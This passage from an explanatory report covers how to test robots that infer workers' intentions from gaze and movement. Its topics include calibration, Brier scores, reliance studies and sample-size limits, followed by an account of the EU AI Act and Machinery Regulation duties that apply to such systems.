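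Fractions of a reach can mislead because reaches differ in duration. Halfway through a reach, the robot has two seconds left to help if the whole reach takes four seconds, but only half a second if it takes one. Testers should therefore also report accuracy against the time remaining.

*HINT-Bench* (Bo, Garrell Zulueta and Sanfeliu, 2025) is a public benchmark for early intent recognition by service robots. It uses three simulated people, trained with reinforcement learning to be collaborative, neutral or adversarial. A recogniser can use either nine numbers about position and movement or 135 that describe the person's skeleton. The test set has 300 episodes. For each kind of behaviour, it includes 500 snapshots at distances of 1 to 5 metres and another 500 at times of 1 to 9 seconds.

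The benchmark's software calculates accuracy, precision, recall, F1, the average time to a correct prediction, resistance to noise and computing delay. These measures don't test whether the system's confidence is justified, and they don't give dangerous mistakes more weight. The people are simulated, so a good score shows only that a method can recognise three programmed styles of behaviour, not that it can infer what a real nurse in a corridor wants.

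The time to a correct prediction depends on how testers define it. Suppose a person takes three seconds to reach for a bolt, and the software's top guesses, updated every half second, are bolt, washer, washer, bolt, bolt, bolt. The first correct guess comes at 0.5 seconds, but the guess stays correct only from 2.0 seconds. The time to a stable correct prediction is more useful, because a robot that acted on every guess would have changed direction twice by then. Testers should also report how many reaches never get a stable correct prediction. If the average leaves out those reaches, a method that fails on every hesitant reach will look faster than it is.

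The recordings should include hesitation and mistakes. The Sokoban clips that Alshehri and colleagues used to collect people's explanations stopped between 25% and 83% of the way through the player's plan. Some players took the shortest path, while others made detours, seemed to change goals or got stuck. A similar mix would suit a test of an intent model.

Some errors are also much worse than others. The table compares two predictors over 500 reaches, counting 50 points each time a predictor misses a reach into the arm's path and 1 point for each unnecessary slowdown.

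| | Missed reaches | Unnecessary slowdowns | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 4 | 10 | 14 | 210 |
| Predictor B | 1 | 40 | 41 | 90 |

Predictor B makes almost three times as many errors but is the better choice. The figure of 50 is a judgement, so it helps to calculate where the answer would change. Here, B is better as long as a missed reach is more than 10 times as bad as a slowdown.

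The same losses determine when the robot should slow down. If p is the probability that the worker is reaching into the arm's path, carrying on has an expected loss of 50p and slowing down has an expected loss of 1 − p. Slowing down has the lower expected loss when p is above 1/51, or about 2%. But this rule works only if events that the software gives a probability of 2% happen about 2% of the time.

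### Calibration and the Brier score

A predictor is calibrated if its predictions come true as often as its confidence implies. Suppose the software makes 200 predictions about which part a worker will reach for, each with 90% confidence, and 150 are right. That is 75%, so its confidence was 15 percentage points too high. If the predictions are independent, the margin of error is about six points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The margin would be wider if all the predictions concerned a few workers, because one person's reaches tend to be alike.

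Testers repeat this comparison at other confidence levels and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of predictions at that level. This average is called the expected calibration error. If the software also made 100 predictions with 60% confidence and 58 were right, the error would be (200 × 15 + 100 × 2) / 300, or about 11 percentage points.

Overconfidence can make a robot take too much control. Under the shared-control rule that Liu and colleagues used, a probability of 0.90 gives the robot 75% of the extra control available, before the adjustment for distance, while a probability of 0.75 gives it 37.5%. A robot that assigns a probability of 0.90 when the evidence supports only 0.75 would therefore take twice as much extra control as it should.

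The Brier score measures how far the whole belief is from the truth. For one prediction, it is

Brier score = Σ (b(g) − y(g))²

where the sum covers all the goals, and y(g) is 1 for the true goal and 0 for the others. Testers average the score over all predictions. It is 0 for complete confidence in the right goal and 2 for complete confidence in a wrong one. In the joystick example, the belief was 0.45 for the tissues, 0.40 for the cup and 0.15 for the bottle. If the user wanted the cup, the score is 0.45² + 0.60² + 0.15², or 0.585. Giving each object one third would have scored 0.667, so the belief was only slightly better than no information.

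For a yes-or-no prediction, testers often use the simpler form (p − y)², which has a maximum of 1. They can apply it to the 200 predictions by asking whether each named part was the right one. The 150 right predictions score 0.1² each and the 50 wrong ones score 0.9² each, so the average is 0.21. If the software had stated 75% confidence, the average would have been 0.1875. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 15-point gap.

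Calibration alone is not enough. If workers use four parts equally often, software that always gives each part a probability of 25% is perfectly calibrated but can't help predict which part a worker will use next. The Brier score penalises both this failure and overconfidence, but it combines them in one number, so testers should report calibration separately.

Designers can often reduce overconfidence without retraining the model. In a network that makes yes-or-no predictions, they can divide the score z by a constant before converting it into a probability. For example, a score of 2.20 gives a probability of 0.90, but dividing the score by 2 first gives 0.75. Using the same constant for every score keeps the ranking of the predictions unchanged. Lowering β has a similar effect in a Boltzmann model. Designers should choose the constant using recordings that are not part of the final test,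 or the calibration will look better than it is.

### Unfamiliar people, places and goals

A model that is calibrated for familiar workers may be overconfident about new ones. Testers can check this by keeping all recordings of some people out of the training data, and then all recordings from some workplaces. Splitting the recordings at random is not enough, because the model could learn a worker's habits from one reach in the training data and use them to predict another in the test data.

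*A Review of Human Intention Recognition Frameworks in Industrial Collaborative Robotics* lists robustness and use across different industrial settings among the field's unsolved problems. It describes a system by Zhao and colleagues that recognised nine hand gestures with 100% accuracy. Combining gesture recognition with eye tracking cut assembly time by 57.6% compared with pressing keys. But people did the assembly in a virtual environment, which could not fully reproduce the delays and instability of real equipment.

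Small datasets make these tests difficult. *Lightweight Visual Reasoning for Socially-Aware Robots* (2026) describes a dataset of ten people with a robot that acted as a tourism assistant at an information desk. The researchers labelled each of 188 events, about 19 per person, as one of five behaviours, such as waiting for a turn or approaching to interrupt. A random split of the events would probably put everyone in both the training and test data. Testing on one new person at a time would be fairer, but it would give only ten results, all from the same robot in the same role.

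It also helps to have people take the test, because a low score for the software means little if the recordings don't contain enough information. *HRIBench* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests how well vision-language models understand people around a robot. People scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on it, so the questions would not explain a model's low score.

Testers can check how the software handles goals missing from its list by asking workers to reach for something unlisted, such as a dropped glove. Suppose workers do this 50 times. In 30 cases, the software reports that no goal fits. In 5, it names a listed part with low confidence, and in 15, it names one with more than 90% confidence. The last 15 are the most worrying, because the robot would act on them. Testers also need to count how often the software reports that no goal fits when the worker does want a listed part. Otherwise, software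 that always gave this answer would pass.

### Whether people understand and decide better

An explanation should help people anticipate what the system will infer. Researchers can test this by pausing a recording of a worker, hiding the system's prediction and asking participants which goal the system predicted. If the system is right 80% of the time, a participant who always identifies the worker's real goal will also match the system's prediction 80% of the time, without understanding how the system works. Researchers should therefore include many cases in which the system is wrong and score them separately.

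Testers can show participants the system's predictions and ask them to press a button as soon as they notice a wrong one. The delay matters, and so does the number of false alarms, because someone who pressed the button for every prediction would catch every mistake.

The most important test is whether people make better decisions. Researchers can calculate two rates:

over-reliance = wrong predictions accepted / all wrong predictions

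under-reliance = right predictions rejected / all right predictions

Suppose participants see 100 predictions, 20 of them wrong. If they accept 12 of the wrong ones, over-reliance is 12/20, or 60%. If they reject 16 of the 80 right ones, under-reliance is 16/80, or 20%. The table compares this result with two possible effects of an explanation, counting each accepted wrong prediction as 5 and each rejected right one as 1.

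| | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 20% | 76 |
| Explanation that makes people accept everything | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Explanation that helps people tell right from wrong | 30% | 10% | 38 |

Participants act on the right goal 80 times out of 100 when the explanation persuades them to accept every prediction. Without an explanation, they do so at most 72 times, even if they choose the right goal whenever they reject a wrong prediction. A test that counted only correct decisions would score the persuasive explanation higher, although it leads to more of the serious mistakes.

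A participant who accepts a prediction may not have relied on it, because they might have reached the same conclusion alone. To check, researchers can ask for an answer before showing the prediction and see whether the participant changes it. But answering first may also make people more critical, so the results may not apply to a worker who sees the prediction immediately. In shared control, researchers need to define acceptance in advance, for example as not steering against the robot for one second.

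Ratings of trust and satisfaction cannot replace these measures, because a fluent explanation can make people feel better about a prediction whether it is right or wrong. Trust and performance diverged in the ship-monitoring study and in the shared-control study with four displays. Ratings are still worth collecting, since people may switch off a display they dislike.

The study also needs a group that works without the system. Predictions can distract or mislead people, and an explanation may then only repair harm that the predictions caused. This could have happened in the ship-monitoring study. The group without the system should have as much time as the others, since explanations tend to slow people down.

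### What 5, 25 and 280 participants can show

The block-building, display and ship-monitoring studies had 5, 25 and 280 participants respectively. Five people are enough to find serious faults, since a problem that affects one person in three has an 87% chance of coming up at least once. That is too few to show how well a system works in general, because even if all five finish the task, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 48% to 100%.

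A study in which 25 people each try two versions has about an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 0.6 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much the improvement varies from person to person. A study of this size is adequate for large effects but could easily miss smaller ones.

A study that divides 280 people equally among four conditions has 70 in each, enough to reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation in scores between two groups. If each person made only one decision about a wrong prediction, over-reliance would have to fall from 60% to about 37% for the study to detect the change reliably. Having each person make several decisions helps, but Alshehri and colleagues' participants all saw the same eight scenarios, so adding participants would not show whether the explanations work for other ships.

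The number of wrong predictions matters as much as the number of people. If a system is right 95% of the time and each of 25 participants sees 20 predictions, the study will include only about 25 wrong ones. An over-reliance rate of 60% would then have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Researchers can add errors, but these should resemble the system's real mistakes, and too many may make participants suspicious.

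### When reading gaze counts as emotion recognition

In the European Union, the factory robot must also meet legal requirements, mainly those of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, changed both laws and postponed several duties.

| Applies from | Rule | Possible effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act, Article 5 | Bans inferring workers' emotions, and perhaps their intentions, from gaze, except for medical or safety reasons |
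| 2 August 2026 | AI Act, Article 50 | The employer must tell people that the system is operating |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | The robot may have to communicate its planned actions and the reasons for them |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for emotion recognition | The manufacturer must make the system's output understandable and allow human oversight |
| 2 August 2028 at the latest | Similar requirements under the Machinery Regulation | They will cover high-risk AI that performs a safety function |

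The AI Act may classify the robot's software as an emotion recognition system even if it ignores emotions. The Act's definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes systems that infer "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Biometric data are personal data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Eye movements tracked by a camera seem to fit this description.

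In its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission explains that detecting an obvious expression, gesture or movement is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion or intention. Software that only detects that a worker has turned their head would therefore fall outside the definition, but software that infers from the turn that the worker wants a bolt may be covered.

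It is somewhat unclear whether gaze counts as biometric data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, uses the term only for data that can identify a particular person. The AI Act's broader definition, which the Commission applies, has no such condition. But an introductory passage of the Act says the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. On that narrower reading, eye movements that could not identify anyone would not count.

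A designer can avoid much of this uncertainty by having the robot infer the next step only from which parts are missing from the tray, which does not require biometric data. The loss in accuracy may be small, since the gearbox system described earlier recognised parts much more reliably than actions.

### The workplace ban and the duty to inform

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not mention intentions, although the definition in Article 3 does. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that intentions seem to fall outside the ban, but the Commission, in its guidelines, interprets the ban as covering both emotions and intentions. The Forum reports that the Dutch data protection authority does the same.

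The wording favours the narrower reading, because the legislators included intentions in one article and left them out of the other. Almost all of the Commission's examples are also about emotions. The example closest to an intention is a system that infers from voice or gestures that a student is furious and about to become violent. But the non-binding guidelines state that "emotions or intentions" should have a wide meaning. A factory that used gaze to predict which bolt a worker wanted would therefore take a legal risk, even though the ban mainly addresses emotional surveillance.

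The safety exception may cover slowing the arm to avoid hitting someone, but it would not cover fetching bolts faster. According to the Forum's account of the guidelines, the exception covers only what is strictly necessary to protect life and health, and companies cannot reuse the data for other purposes. The employer therefore could not use gaze data collected for safety to check whether workers were paying attention.

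If the ban does not apply, the employer must still tell people that the system is operating. Article 50, which sets this duty, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The Commission explains in its answers to common questions that employees acting under a company's instructions are not separate deployers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that people must be told no later than when they are first exposed to the system.

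The factory must therefore tell everyone whose eyes the camera will track, including workers, visitors and maintenance staff, before it first tracks them. A notice could explain that the robot uses gaze to predict which part someone will take. Article 50 does not require the robot to show each inference, so a factory could comply and still leave workers unable to see when the robot has inferred the wrong part.

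### Transparency and human oversight

Emotion recognition systems that the AI Act does not ban are generally high-risk under it, so Articles 13 and 14 apply. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover topics such as accuracy, known risks and oversight. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

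For the gaze-reading robot, the manufacturer could report accuracy at different stages of a reach, calibration for new workers and results for unlisted parts. A display of the part the robot has inferred and a way to reject it would help with oversight. Neither article requires a Brier score or sets a maximum rate of over-reliance, but a study of reliance would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a stop button alone. Article 13 mainly protects the company that uses the robot, so a technical manual could satisfy it without giving the worker at the bench a useful explanation.

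These duties will apply to emotion recognition from 2 December 2027, after the European Union postponed them from August 2026. A system design already on the market by then is generally exempt until it changes significantly, and the manufacturer can keep selling new units of it. In some cases, a provider can also avoid high-risk status by showing that its system poses no significant risk, but it has to document that assessment.

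### Robots as machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. Under its safety requirements, machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must, where relevant, communicate their planned actions to operators in an understandable way, including what they will do and why. A manufacturer might argue that a model that stops learning before sale does not have self-evolving behaviour.

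This duty concerns only the robot's plan, but the plan is hard to separate from the worker's intent when that intent is the reason for it. From "Moving left to fetch a washer", the worker learns what the robot will do. From "Fetching a washer because you looked at the washer tray", the worker also learns what the robot inferred and can correct it. If gaze did not drive the prediction, the second message would be misleading, so the manufacturer should test whether such explanations are faithful.

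Under the 2026 changes, software used only for assistance or convenience is also not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Fetching bolts is a form of assistance, but the exemption would not apply if a wrong guess could swing the robot's arm into someone.

Software that slows the arm to prevent collisions is a safety component. If the machine also requires an independent safety assessment, the software is high-risk for that reason, and most of the AI Act will not apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on transparency, oversight and accuracy, among others. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that their practical effect will depend on how the Commission writes them.

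Articles 5 and 50 are not on the list of AI Act articles that still apply to such safety components. Read literally, the list would exempt the collision software from the workplace ban and the duty to inform. However, the article that classifies the software as high-risk does not apply until August 2028, and it is unclear how the exemption affects software that is also an emotion recognition system. The employer would be wise to tell workers about both uses of their gaze.

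### What the robot safety standard covers

ISO 10218:2025 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Where people share a robot's workspace, the standard relies mainly on physical limits, such as the distance between the person and the robot, their speeds, and the force of any contact. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot must keep far enough away to stop before a person can reach it. If the robot needs half a second to detect someone and stop, a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second, a common assumption for walking speed, could cover 0.8 metres before it stops. The required distance also allows for the robot's movement and for measurement errors.

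This calculation does not depend on what the person wants. The standard does not give a method for inferring a worker's goal, a minimum accuracy for an intent model, or a way to explain the inference. A designer could use gaze to slow the robot earlier than the standard requires. But gaze would be a poor reason to let the robot come closer, because someone looking at the bolts may still trip and fall toward the arm.

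### Keeping inferred intent private

Besides which parts workers need, a record of where they look and what the robot infers from it could show who hesitates, who looks away often and who is slower in the afternoon. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a system that infers from facial expressions in meetings that an employee intends to resign.

The GDPR applies to personal data even when they are not biometric. The Forum describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data but still found several breaches of the GDPR. It also stressed that employees need particular protection because of their subordinate position.

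Checking calibration, however, requires a record of how confident each prediction was and whether it was right. The factory can store this with the predicted part and the part the worker took, and delete the video, the eye movements and the worker's identity. These records are enough to detect overconfidence, but not to test the model on people who weren't in its training data, because they don't show which reaches came from the same person. For that test, the manufacturer could record volunteers from outside the factory, since employees may not feel free to refuse.
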